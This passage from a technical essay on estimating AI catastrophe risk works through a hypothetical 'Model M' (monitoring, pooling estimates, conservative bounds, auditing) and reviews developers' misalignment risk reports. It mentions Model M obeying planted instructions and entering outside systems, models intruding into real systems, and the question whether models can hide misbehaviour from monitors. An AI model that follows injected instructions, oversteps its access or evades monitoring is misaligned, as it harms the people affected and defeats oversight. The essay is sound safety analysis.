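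Popov calls his examples contrived, and he assumes that evidence about one condition doesn't change beliefs about another. The rise in this example also depends on the test miles representing future use. If the developer chose the routes, the assessor would learn little from the share of city miles about where customers will drive. And if the assessor already knew what share of customers' miles would be in the city, accident-free driving could only lower the estimate.

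The same could happen with Model M if we learned during a clean first month that customers had connected it to many more critical systems than planned. A month without a catastrophe would do very little to offset the added risk.

### Continuous monitoring

Popov's model follows changes in how people use a system. *CENTRY*, the monitoring proposal that defines risk as expected harm, also tries to detect changes in the system itself. It predicts how the AI will interact with its surroundings, measures how much the real interactions differ, infers what could explain the difference, and updates its beliefs before predicting again.

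*CENTRY* separates fast changes from slow ones. One set of hidden variables tracks ordinary variation in use, while three others represent lasting risk from the system's datasets, hardware and models. Suppose the permission check normally blocks 50 of Model M's commands a day, and the number rises to 400. A simple alarm would show only that something was wrong. *CENTRY* would estimate whether the data, the hardware or the model was the most likely source, and could restrict the use of that component while people investigated.

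The proposal's mathematical guarantees hold only under stated assumptions. According to the proposal, behaviour alone may not reveal which component is responsible. The basic version omits external tools, human oversight and interactions between AI systems. All three mattered in the 2026 incidents, though a developer could add them.

*CENTRY* does not measure the probability of catastrophe directly. To turn a rise in blocked commands into a yearly risk, the developer would still need to estimate how often such commands get through and how often they escalate. A monitor that flags unexpected behavior can also miss dangerous behavior that occurs regularly. If Model M had tried to enter outside systems since its first day, *CENTRY* might learn to predict those attempts accurately, and they would no longer stand out unless somebody had already identified them as harmful.

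## Combining estimates that disagree

An assessor who uses several of these methods to estimate the probability of the same catastrophe will probably get different answers, because the methods need different inputs and tend to go wrong in different ways.

| | What it needs | What it returns | Smallest probability it can support alone | Typical error | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
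| Expert judgement | A varied panel, precise questions, seed questions | A degree of belief about almost any event | About 1 in 100, since nobody can check answers far below that | Ranges that are too narrow | Either way |
| Comparable systems | A class of similar systems and a full count of their failures | A failure rate for the class | About 0.5 divided by the number of cases (4% for 12 earlier models) | Up to 250-fold between classes, in Model M's case | Too low if the new system is more dangerous than the class |
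| Testing and simulation | The model, realistic tasks, a reliable grader | A failure rate per answer, session or task | About 3 divided by the number of clean tests, or lower for a failure specified in advance | Often within a factor of 10 for a known failure, no limit for an unknown one | Usually too low |
| Operating experience | Complete records and a thorough search for incidents | A near-miss rate and an upper limit on the catastrophe rate | About 3 divided by the number of clean sessions | Missed incidents, changes to the system | Too low if incidents go unnoticed, too high after a successful fix |

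An event tree organizes these four kinds of evidence but adds no new evidence. Jackson and colleagues would like analysts to combine expert, historical and experimental data, but they say how to do this properly is an open problem. They also note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without test results or incidents, so an expert's estimate is not fully independent of the other evidence.

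Suppose Model M's developer has three pre-release estimates of the top event's probability in 2027. The expert panel's estimate is 1 in 100, and the estimate from comparable systems is 1 in 1,000. The event tree, filled in with test data after the developer strengthened the permission check, gives 1 in 100,000. The tolerance is 1 in 10,000, so Model M passes only on the event tree's estimate.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

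The arithmetic mean of the three estimates is 0.37%. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is 0.046%. Both are above the tolerance, but the choice of formula changes the combined estimate by a factor of about eight.

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each formula gives the correct probability. The arithmetic mean is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. An analyst who uses it for Model M is in effect giving each method a one-in-three chance of being right. In a similar case from the online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the reader can't tell which to trust; the arithmetic mean is 5.5%.

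The experts' figure alone supplies 91% of Model M's 0.37%, and the result would hardly change if the tree gave a probability of zero.

The geometric mean is a simple form of logarithmic pooling, which averages the logarithms of the odds, p / (1 − p). For small probabilities, the odds nearly equal p. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets this as averaging the strength of the experts' evidence. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), logarithmic pooling typically does better than the arithmetic mean on real data, perhaps because it gives low probabilities more weight. But researchers can only score forecasts of events whose outcomes they know, and those scores can hardly show whether an estimate of 1 in 100,000 is credible.

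Low estimates strongly influence a geometric mean. If the developer revised the tree's figure from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million, the geometric mean would fall tenfold, to 0.0046%. Model M would then meet its tolerance, although the estimates from the experts and the comparable systems would still be much higher.

A third approach multiplies the odds, as Bayes' rule does with independent pieces of evidence. It requires that all three estimates start from the same prior and use separate evidence. Because each estimate already contains the prior, the analyst has to divide the extra copies back out:

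combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × odds₃) / (prior odds)²

The result for Model M depends enormously on the prior:

| Shared prior | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

A lower prior gives a higher combined estimate. Experts who started at 1 in 10,000 and ended at 1 in 100 must have seen strong evidence of danger, while experts who started and ended at 1 in 100 saw none. An analyst who doesn't know where each estimate started can't use this rule.

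Tammet and colleagues used simulated gamblers to measure the cost of choosing the wrong formula. The gamblers divided their money between two outcomes according to the pooled probability. When two reports rested on independent evidence, a gambler who averaged them finished 100 rounds with about 1/478 as much money as one who multiplied the odds. When only one report applied, the gambler who averaged grew steadily richer, while the one who multiplied lost money. The geometric mean did almost as well there as the arithmetic mean. The experiments used two reports at a time, usually with moderate probabilities, so the choice between the two means could still matter when estimates differ a thousandfold.

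*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes two reasonable requirements that no formula for pooling estimates can meet together. First, pooling the estimates and then updating on new data should give the same answer as updating first and then pooling. The arithmetic mean fails this requirement. Second, pooling the estimates for each part of a risk and adding the results should give the same answer as pooling the estimates of the total. The geometric mean fails this one.

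For example, suppose the experts divide their 1% into 0.9% for misuse and 0.1% for accidents, while the estimates from comparable systems are 0.01% and 0.09%. The geometric mean of the two totals is 0.32%, but pooling misuse and accidents separately and then adding them gives 0.19%. Some statisticians argue that the two results needn't match, because a pooled figure isn't any one person's belief. Still, the developer should decide whether to pool parts or totals before seeing which gives the lower number.

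### Evidence that counts twice

Multiplying odds is especially risky when methods share evidence. Suppose two assessors both start from a prior of 1 in 1,000 and read the same test result, which is ten times more likely if Model M is safe. Each lowers the estimate to about 1 in 10,000. Treating their reports as independent counts the test twice and gives about 1 in 100,000. The geometric mean gives the correct answer here, about 1 in 10,000. Tammet and colleagues find it exact when reports repeat the same evidence.

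The evidence behind Model M's three estimates overlaps. The experts read the developer's test results, which were also used in the tree. The tree's figure for how often operators fail to restore power came from an expert panel. Investigators' reports on past blackouts may have influenced both the panel and the choice of comparable systems. Agreement between the estimates would therefore be weaker support than it seemed.

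One remedy is to list the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate before combining the estimates. Tammet and colleagues do this for chains of reasoning that share uncertain premises, counting each shared premise once. With three or more chains, they have to combine them all at once, because reducing two chains to a single number first discards the information about which premises those two share with the others.

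### When the argument itself may be wrong

The tree's figure of 1 in 100,000 holds only if the tree is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this applies to every calculated risk, and that it matters most when the calculated risk is very low. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

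In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is. The reader's estimate should then be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's.

For Model M, suppose there is a 5% chance that the tree misses the main pathway to catastrophe, and that the yearly risk is 1 in 100 if it does:

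0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00051

The combined estimate is about 1 in 2,000, which is about fifty times the tree's estimate, and 98% of it comes from the possibility that the tree is wrong.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt can lower an estimate as easily as raise it, but they note that when the original figure is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. Doubt could lower the experts' 1% estimate. If there were a 5% chance that the panel had misunderstood Model M, and the real risk in that case were 1 in 10,000, the estimate would fall only to 0.95%.

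Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was a failure of the model. Its designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation errors are common. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly through rounding and copying mistakes.

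The 5% for Model M covers only a missing pathway, which is a fault in the model. If there is also a 1% chance that the theory is inadequate and a 1% chance of a serious miscalculation, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 93%. If the risk is still 1 in 100 whenever the argument is unsound, the total rises to about 1 in 1,400.

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument needs its own estimate. Ord and colleagues consider this the hardest term in the formula. For example, physicists had estimated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator, had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of destroying the Earth, partly because natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that nobody could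 observe a destroyed Earth, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected for this and estimated an even lower risk, below one in a trillion.

### What 99% confidence guarantees

An assessor who can't estimate the risk if the argument fails can assume the worst. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who is willing to state only one thing, that the failure probability is below y with confidence 1 − x. The least favourable belief that fits this statement puts a probability of 1 − x on a failure rate of exactly y, and a probability of x on certain failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

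x + y − xy

If the expert is 99% confident that the probability of failure is below 1 in 100,000, the upper bound on the overall probability is 0.01001, or about 1 in 100. Almost all of this comes from the 1% of doubt, which the bound treats as certain failure and which is a thousand times larger than 1 in 100,000. To guarantee that Model M meets its tolerance using the same claim, the assessor would need 99.991% confidence in it.

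The formula can be used to check reasoning that Bishop and colleagues found in the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor's protection software. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. At one stage, assessors seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident of that figure, they could treat a weaker claim of 1 in 1,000 as certain. Under the formula, this would have required 99.91% confidence in the original claim.

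The bound falls quickly with successful operation, because a system that always fails would fail on the first demand. Bishop and colleagues give an example in which an expert is 99% sure that a failure probability is below 1 in 2,000. The bound starts at about 1 in 95 and falls to about 1 in 1,750 after 50 demands without a failure. As with the earlier conservative bounds, it can never go below the expert's original 1 in 2,000.

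For Model M's yearly probability, however, each demand is a whole year. If the assessor starts out 99% confident that the probability is at most 1 in 100,000, one clean year would improve the guarantee from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 400. Reaching the tolerance would take 41 clean years with the same model and the same pattern of use. That is far less than the 30,000 years needed without a prior belief, but it holds only if the assessor can justify the original 99%.

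The analyst also has to apply the bound to the period that matters. Bishop and colleagues warn against extending a bound for one demand to many. An analyst who is 99% confident that the failure rate per session is tiny may only be able to guarantee that the chance of failure in any one session is at most about 1 in 100. Treating 1 in 100 as the failure rate for 3.65 billion independent sessions would make catastrophe almost certain, even if the 1% doubt concerned a single flaw shared by all the sessions.

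### Does the doubt swamp the evidence?

A developer might object that these allowances make testing pointless, because a 5% doubt chosen in a meeting overrides the tree's figure of 1 in 100,000, which took thousands of hours of work. Someone can raise the same doubt about any argument, including any later one.

Ord and colleagues say that adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all the arguments are wrong. They praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for this reason. Several physical theories imply that any black hole the collider made would evaporate almost at once. If that is wrong, a black hole probably couldn't lose its electric charge, which it would have to do to be dangerous. If that is wrong too, the survival of very dense stars shows that such black holes don't grow fast enough to threaten the Earth. Ord and colleagues still thought the stakes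 justified more work on the chance that the whole analysis was flawed.

The failure probabilities of two safety arguments can be multiplied only if the arguments are independent. Suppose the developer has two arguments that Model M is safe, and both assume a complete list of the critical systems it can reach. There is a 95% chance that the list is complete. Each argument also needs a separate, independent assumption that is 90% likely to hold. Each argument then has a 14.5% chance of failing, and multiplying those figures gives about a 2% chance that both fail. The actual chance is about 6%, because an incomplete list defeats both arguments.

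Another worry is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. A developer can't use that reply for Model M, because releasing it could plausibly cause a disaster that holding it back would not.

The allowance is not a measurement, as the objection says. If the chance of a missing pathway could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, and the risk in that case from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, their product varies 2,000-fold. The assessor needs some record to narrow that range. Feynman found one for the Space Shuttle's main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise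 in the next 250,000 seconds, which is as long as one engine runs in 500 flights. He therefore put the chance of a surprise at 1 in 500 per engine per flight, far above management's 1 in 100,000. Model M's developer could similarly count how often reviews of its earlier event trees had found a pathway larger than everything already in them.

The formula is most useful for showing which doubts are worth reducing. The next table changes parts of the calculation for Model M's tree.

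| Improvement | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,000 |
| Tree's own figure falls tenfold | 1 in 2,000 |
| Chance of a missing main pathway falls from 5% to 1% | 1 in 9,100 |
| Risk if the pathway is missing falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Both of these doubts fall | 1 in 50,000 |

More testing of the pathways already in the tree would achieve almost nothing. Searching for missing pathways would help a good deal, and limiting the harm Model M can do, for instance to one substation at a time, would help even more.

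Some uncertainty shrinks only with experience. Hamlin found that the Shuttle became much safer only after accidents had exposed the main causes of risk. NASA's shuttle manager, John Shannon, said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time", collectSPACE reports. But it is worse to drop the analysis because the results are unwelcome. Harry Jones, of NASA's Ames Research Center, writes that the Apollo programme's estimates of the chance of a fatal accident were so alarming that managers ended risk analysis to avoid worrying the public. He concludes that the Shuttle's designers then accepted a risk that was unknown and far too high.

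### Model M's combined estimate

The doubt about a missing pathway applies mainly to the tree, because the other two estimates don't depend on a list of pathways. The developer should therefore correct the tree's figure to 1 in 2,000 before pooling. The arithmetic mean of the three estimates is then 0.38% and the geometric mean 0.17%, so the two means differ by a factor of about two instead of eight.

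The arithmetic mean is the better choice here. The estimates disagree mostly because the methods make different assumptions, and the developer doesn't know which assumptions to trust. The arithmetic mean is also harder to lower by producing one very small estimate. Model M's combined estimate is therefore 0.38% for the year, or about 1 in 260, which is 38 times the tolerance.

The sensitivity analysis in the table changes one input at a time to show how much this result depends on each. The range for comparable systems comes from the three reference classes considered earlier, and the other ranges are assumptions.

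| Input | Range tried | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 0.38% | 0.17% |
| Experts' estimate | 0.1% to 5% | 0.08% to 1.7% | 0.08% to 0.29% |
| Comparable systems | 0.015% to 3.8% | 0.36% to 1.6% | 0.09% to 0.58% |
| Tree's own figure | 0.0001% to 0.01% | 0.38% to 0.39% | 0.17% to 0.18% |
| Chance that the tree misses the main pathway | 1% to 20% | 0.37% to 0.43% | 0.10% to 0.27% |
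| Risk if it does | 0.1% to 10% | 0.37% to 0.53% | 0.08% to 0.37% |

Every result is at least about eight times the tolerance of 0.01%. If all five inputs took their most favourable values together, the arithmetic mean would be 0.039% and the geometric mean 0.012%, both still above the tolerance. The developer can therefore conclude that Model M fails its test without first settling these disagreements, though it can't say precisely how dangerous the model is. If the tolerance were 0.1%, whether Model M passed would depend on how far the developer trusted the experts.

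Changing one input at a time can hide links between inputs. The experts' estimate of 1 in 100 and the 1 in 100 risk after a missed pathway might come from the same panel, so both could be too high. Lowering either figure tenfold cuts the geometric mean to 0.08%, and lowering both cuts it to 0.04%.

Jackson and colleagues treat disagreement between models as information about which assumptions matter most. For Model M, the obvious next step is to ask the experts why their estimate is a thousand times the tree's, which would be more useful than averaging the estimates again. If they describe a pathway the tree lacks, the developer can add it. If they were thinking of AI in general, or of a model without safeguards, they may lower their estimate.

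### One number, a range or a bound

The right form for the result depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a rough figure or a lower bound may be enough to choose between safeguards, because two risk models can give different estimates of total damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order. An event tree with no allowance for missing pathways gives a lower bound if its branches are accurate, because unlisted pathways can only add to the total.

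Deciding whether Model M is safe enough to release requires an upper bound or a cautious estimate. With 95% confidence that the yearly risk is at most the tree's 1 in 100,000, the formula from Bishop and colleagues gives an upper bound of about 5%. That is a hundred times the 1 in 2,000 estimate, which assumes a 1 in 100 risk if the tree is wrong. The developer can report both figures if it says which is the upper bound and which is the best estimate.

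Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number when the methods disagree and nobody can defend precise weights for them. For Model M, the three estimates after the correction range from 0.05% to 1%. This is not a 90% interval, because the developer has no grounds for claiming a 90% chance that it contains the true value.

If another calculation needs a single number, for instance when an insurer adds Model M's risk to that of its other customers, the developer should supply the combined 0.38%. Using the tree's own estimate of 1 in 100,000 would leave doubts about the tree out of the insurer's total.

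## Reporting an estimate and judging someone else's

A regulator who received only the figure 0.38% for Model M couldn't tell what event it covered, where it came from or what might change it. The developer could fit the missing information on one page.

| Part of the report | Entry for Model M |
|---|---|
| Event and exposure | At least one incident involving Model M's use in 2027 that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or costs more than $1 billion, over 3.65 billion planned sessions |
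| Result | 0.38% for the year, against a tolerance of 0.01% |
| Range | 0.05% to 1%, which is the spread between methods and not a 90% interval |
| Evidence by source | Expert panel 1 in 100, comparable systems 1 in 1,000, event tree 1 in 2,000 |
| Main assumptions | A 5% chance that the tree misses the main pathway, and a yearly risk of 1 in 100 if it does |
| Dependence | The experts read test results that also went into the tree |
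| Largest contributors | The experts supply 87% of the average, and the possible missing pathway supplies 98% of the tree's figure |
| What would change the result | The experts name a pathway the tree lacks, a harmful command gets past the permission check, or customers connect far more critical systems than planned |

The developer should write the last row before release, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain each incident away. Jackson and colleagues recommend tracking every assumption with its supporting evidence and the level of confidence in it, so that analysts can quickly find which figures are affected by news. The experts at their workshop generally preferred to update a risk model when the evidence changes, such as after a new kind of attack, rather than only on a fixed schedule.

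### Questions for an auditor

An auditor who receives such a page can test it with questions that each expose a particular mistake.

| Question | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|
| Is the figure for a message, a session or a year, and does it cover stolen copies? | A small unit or a narrow system makes the risk look low |
| Did the analyst choose the reference classes before calculating their rates? | The analyst picked a class for its low rate |
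| How often did the experts' 90% ranges contain the known answers? | The experts are overconfident |
| How high a failure rate could easily have passed the same test? | The developer treats a clean record as proof of safety |
| How many planted failures did the grader catch? | Missed failures count as good behaviour |
| Which records did the developer search for near misses? | The developer found no incidents because it didn't look |
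| Which one assumption, if false, would defeat several safeguards or arguments? | The analyst multiplied probabilities that depend on each other |
| How likely is the risk model to be wrong, and what is the risk if it is? | The analyst took a tiny calculated risk at face value |
| Did the developer fix the tolerance before it saw the estimate? | The developer moved the limit to fit the result |

Some honest answers would help an attacker. Jackson and colleagues therefore favour tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the main findings and trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and numbers. For Model M, the public could learn that safety depends heavily on the permission check, while only the auditor would see which commands get past it.

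The auditor also needs to be independent. Workshop participants objected to any organisation auditing a developer it also sells services to, and the paper suggests assigning auditors at random as one way to limit conflicts of interest. The participants also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a danger in good faith before fixing it, since those companies could otherwise have good reason to keep quiet.

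### From an estimate to a decision

An estimate can settle a release decision only if someone has specified how much risk is acceptable. The US benchmark for nuclear reactors is a core-damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A hundred reactors that barely met it would average one core-damage accident per century. The worldwide rate of core-melt accidents has been about twice the benchmark.

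Model M's tolerance is also 1 in 10,000 a year, but it limits the top event, which is the harm itself. The nuclear benchmark limits core melts, which can happen without killing anyone, as at Three Mile Island, because other barriers stand between the fuel and the public. A closer equivalent for Model M would limit an earlier step, such as taking control of a power grid without permission, and analysts would have more evidence about whether a developer met that limit.

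AI has no accepted equivalent. In their paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues found that companies' limits generally lacked explicit probabilities, though a few contained other numbers. The AI company Magic used a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure as a limit. xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key hacking tasks, but it later dropped the figure. Most of the limits are yes-or-no tests of capability that use undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant".

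In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider limits on risk more principled than limits on capability but harder to check reliably. They therefore advise companies to choose an acceptable risk, use it to help set capability limits, and rely mainly on those limits for now.

Suppose 200 groups a year try to use Model M for a mass-casualty attack, and the developer allocates its whole risk tolerance to these attacks. Each group's chance of success must then stay below 1 in 2 million. The developer could ask experts which score on a laboratory troubleshooting test would imply a higher chance, and require stronger safeguards above that score. The link between the score and the risk would still be a judgement, but other experts could challenge it.

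Max Tegmark of MIT and three colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers estimate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a highly advanced AI. They named it after Arthur Compton, a physicist who considered whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Published estimates would make developers' beliefs about this danger easier to compare, but they would leave out misuse and ordinary accidents, and someone would still have to decide what probability was too high.

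### What the EU Code requires

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to model and estimate the risks of their most advanced models. Risk modelling means tracing how a model could lead to large-scale harm, and risk estimation means judging how likely and how severe that harm is. The estimate can be a score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution, and it can be qualitative, so a rating such as "unlikely" could meet the format requirement without a percentage. Companies must also define measurable tiers for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but they can base these on capabilities.

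A regulator would find it hard to compare two companies' estimates if one reports "low" and the other reports 0.4%. The Code requires the "state of the art" but doesn't define it, so the regulator can't easily reject the vaguer answer as out of date.

### What developers publish

Anthropic uses words to rate the risk of catastrophe from misaligned action. The first rating below comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

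| Date | Models | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | "very low, but not fully negligible" | Bowman and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "very low", corrected from "low" in the summary | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | "low rather than very low" | Anthropic |

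Anthropic changed the rating to "low" in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November.

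The reasoning behind the August rating is much more detailed than the rating itself. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* explains the formula Anthropic uses. Anthropic divides misalignment into three types and, for each, multiplies the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. It then argues for a verbal rating for most of these terms.

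| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low, for probability and harm together | | Low |

Anthropic's grounds include experience with earlier models, tests for misaligned behaviour, and monitoring of the models' work inside the company. It also deliberately trained some models to misbehave and found the misbehaviour easy to notice.

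Many of these arguments depend on the same claim, that the models probably can't misbehave without leaving evidence Anthropic would detect. If that claim is false, the clean tests and monitoring records lose much of their value. Anthropic acknowledges this dependence, but a reader can't work out how much it adds to the total risk, because Anthropic gives no probability for either the claim or the total.

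In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz questions another claim, that Anthropic's list of eight pathways to catastrophe is sufficient. Anthropic explains why each of the eight is under control. Mowshowitz replies that this gives little evidence that an unexpected pathway would be under control too, because the company prepared for those eight in particular. One way to test this would be to have outsiders list their own pathways, then count how many the existing safeguards would stop.

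Anthropic's misalignment rating also leaves out honest mistakes. The fatal error with hospital infusion pumps, for example, would count towards Model M's top event but not towards the rating.

Outside review has been uneven. METR reviewed the 2025 pilot. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews of risk reports, but Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not request one for the August report. Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal documents, messages and code to look for omissions or misstatements. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and that the model began by disclosing its conflict of interest. A model that reads quickly and has that much access could find things a person would miss, but it can't replace an independent auditor, especially when the question is whether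 Claude models hide misbehaviour.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also define their thresholds in words. According to Jackson and colleagues, OpenAI uses the levels "High" and "Critical", and one of Google's cyber thresholds is "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI publishes many measured rates of misbehaviour, including those from its deployment simulations, but these don't show how often the misbehaviour would lead to catastrophe.

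### The dispute over numbers

Critics of numerical estimates worry about false precision. Jackson and colleagues report that some of their workshop participants doubted whether the available data could support very detailed risk models. Adding steps can make a model look more accurate while its result depends on guesses that nobody can check. A detailed model can also hide disagreement. Experts may agree on each narrow question and still disagree about the total risk. The analyst's choice of how to combine their answers then determines the result.

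Developers may also choose numbers to justify a release they already want. They have strong commercial reasons to prefer low estimates, and every risk model contains many figures that an analyst could lower slightly. If an analyst made each of five multiplied factors 40% lower than the evidence supported, the total would fall by a factor of about 13.

Supporters answer that a verbal rating contains the same guesses in a form that is harder to check. Suppose Model M's developer calls three successive steps "unlikely", and a reader takes that to mean between 1% and 10% for each. The product is anywhere from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000, so Model M's risk could be a hundred times below its tolerance or ten times above it. Similarly, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its correction from "low" to "very low" changed the stated risk by a factor of two or a thousand.

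The Space Shuttle gives evidence both for and against reporting a number. NASA management's figure made the shuttle look far safer than it was, but because it was a number, Feynman could show how implausible it was. That would have been harder if the managers had only called the risk "very low".

Anthropic's threshold for the automation of AI research shows how a number can clarify a disagreement. As of August, the threshold was twice the pace of progress before AI assistance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagrees. Readers can see that the answer depends on how much to trust an estimate just below 2.

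Mowshowitz had less information for judging the risk from biological weapons. Anthropic reported that none of the research plans experts wrote with Mythos 5.2's help scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and he asks what score would have triggered the next threshold. He thinks the company's ratings are ultimately based on "vibes", although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

SaferAI's researchers take a position between the two sides. They publish their cyberattack figures for criticism but advise against basing decisions on them. This seems right for most AI estimates at present, because a number can help people find where they disagree well before it is good enough to settle a close decision.

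Developers could avoid much of the false precision by reporting broad, defined bands. Model M's developer could use "low" for a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and "moderate" for one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Its estimate of 0.38% would then be "moderate", as would any figure from about a quarter of that to two and a half times that, but an auditor could still find that rating wrong.

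### Backtesting on smaller harms

Analysts usually validate a risk model by backtesting, which means comparing its predictions with what happened. Insurers, for example, can check a flood model against flood records. No such records exist for an AI catastrophe, but a model of that risk often also predicts smaller harms, or earlier steps toward a catastrophe, that are common enough to count.

The event tree for the power grid predicts that Model M will read 40 planted instructions a year and obey 5% of them. Suppose the developer compares these predictions with the first six months of use.

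| Step | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Model M reads a planted instruction | 20 | 45 |
| Model M obeys it | 1 | 9 |

If the cases were independent, nine or more would occur in only about one in a million half-years at the predicted rate, so the prediction is almost certainly wrong. The estimate for this pathway should rise about ninefold if the later steps stay the same. Before raising it, the auditor should check whether one attacker planted all nine instructions, because the cases would then be closer to a single event.

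The backtest provides much less evidence about the later steps. Suppose the permission check blocked all nine harmful commands. A check that normally misses one in ten would still have a 39% chance of doing that. A tree can therefore predict planted instructions perfectly and still greatly underestimate the probability of a blackout.

Analysts should record their predictions before the results come in, as OpenAI did in its second forecast for GPT-5.4. Otherwise they can adjust the model until it fits what happened. Checking a model against past attacks is also difficult because, as Jackson and colleagues warn, sources often disagree about how much damage an attack caused, and incident records seldom show what AI contributed. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to find attacks made without AI for comparison.

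Controlled experiments can test some steps in a risk model directly. In an uplift study, researchers give some novices access to an AI model and compare their success at a task with that of novices without access. If the risk model for Model M assumes that access raises novices' success at a hacking exercise from 10% to 20%, and the study finds that it rises to 50%, the developer has to revise that step. The study would not show how many of those novices would attempt a real attack.

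Developers can also test their claims about monitoring against past incidents. Anthropic's argument that risk is low relies partly on noticing misbehaviour and stopping it, yet the company found its models' intrusions into real systems only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search old records. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice something worse. The late discovery doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, because the intrusions happened in tests, which may be monitored differently from the company's ordinary work. But an auditor could rerun the case to see whether the current monitors would raise an alarm in time.
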